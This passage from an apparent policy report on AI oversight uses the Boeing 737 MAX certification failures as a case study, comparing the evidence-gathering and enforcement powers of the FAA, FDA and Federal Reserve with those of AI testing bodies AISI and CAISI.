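The FDA and the Federal Reserve had most of the relevant facts, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. When that sensor failed on the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

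During development, Boeing extended MCAS from rare high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots had to learn agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the more powerful version. AI testers run a similar risk when a developer changes a model after giving them an early copy.

The US House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One of its main findings, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, was that Boeing had withheld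 crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

Boeing had commercial reasons to say little. It was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes, and was under pressure to hold down costs and keep to its schedule. It also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new model without expensive simulator training, and a system that pilots had to study would have weakened that selling point. Confidentiality ordinarily protects an aircraft maker's designs from competitors, but here Boeing's silence also protected its sales pitch to airlines.

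The FAA also relied on Boeing employees for some of the certification work, under a long-standing arrangement that lets some of a manufacturer's staff act on the agency's behalf. The committee called the result "conflicted representation", since these employees depended for their jobs on the company whose aircraft they were assessing.

On its previous flight, the day before the first crash, the Indonesian aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out that two switches would cut power to the motor moving the tail, and the crew landed safely. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Boeing's silence about MCAS was therefore only one cause of the crash, along with a faulty sensor and the incomplete log. Still, pilots who knew the system existed would have had a better chance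 of recognising it.

The FAA also kept some of what it knew private. After the first crash, its staff estimated that more crashes were likely over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the system. The agency sent pilots emergency instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Passengers didn't see the estimate until after the second crash.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee concluded that the rules were defective, because an aircraft could satisfy them and still crash twice in five months. Similarly, a completed government test does not guarantee that an AI model is safe.

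In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including later changes to them, and the FAA has more control over the company employees who work on its behalf. The law mainly increased what the regulator sees, and the public still sees little of an aircraft's design file. That was a sensible priority for a fault like this one, since the FAA could not have published information it had not been given.

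A comparable duty could help AI testers by requiring developers to report any important change between the test and the launch. The comparison with aviation no longer holds after an accident. Crashes are hard to hide, flight recorders preserve evidence, and investigators in the country concerned normally publish a report. If someone used an AI model to help plan an attack, investigators might never find out that the model was involved.

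### What legal powers added

All three regulators could demand evidence, and could act against a company that failed to satisfy them. AISI and CAISI have neither power.

| | FDA | Federal Reserve | FAA | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can demand evidence | Yes, before a drug goes on sale | Yes, at any time | Yes, before certification and afterwards | No |
| Can stop or restrict the company | Can refuse approval | Can limit a bank's activities and impose penalties | Can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet | No, though other officials may be able to |
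| What it normally publishes | Reviews of new drugs it has approved | Stress-test results, but not examiners' warnings | Certificates and safety orders, but not full designs | Selected reports |

Legal power helped the FDA most, because companies had to submit even the trials with unfavorable results before they could sell their drugs. But readers of medical journals did not benefit from that power until Congress also required companies to publish their results.

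The other two cases show how a regulator can fail to use its powers. The Federal Reserve could have acted against Silicon Valley Bank months earlier, and the FAA could have asked more about MCAS. A law that gave AISI or CAISI the right to test every frontier model would solve the problem of access, but testers could still ask the wrong questions or wait too long to act on the answers.

They would also need more people. By 2021, the Federal Reserve had about 20 staff supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone, and the review still listed limited resources among the possible reasons for its failure. CAISI's small budget has to cover the models of every leading American developer and several Chinese ones.
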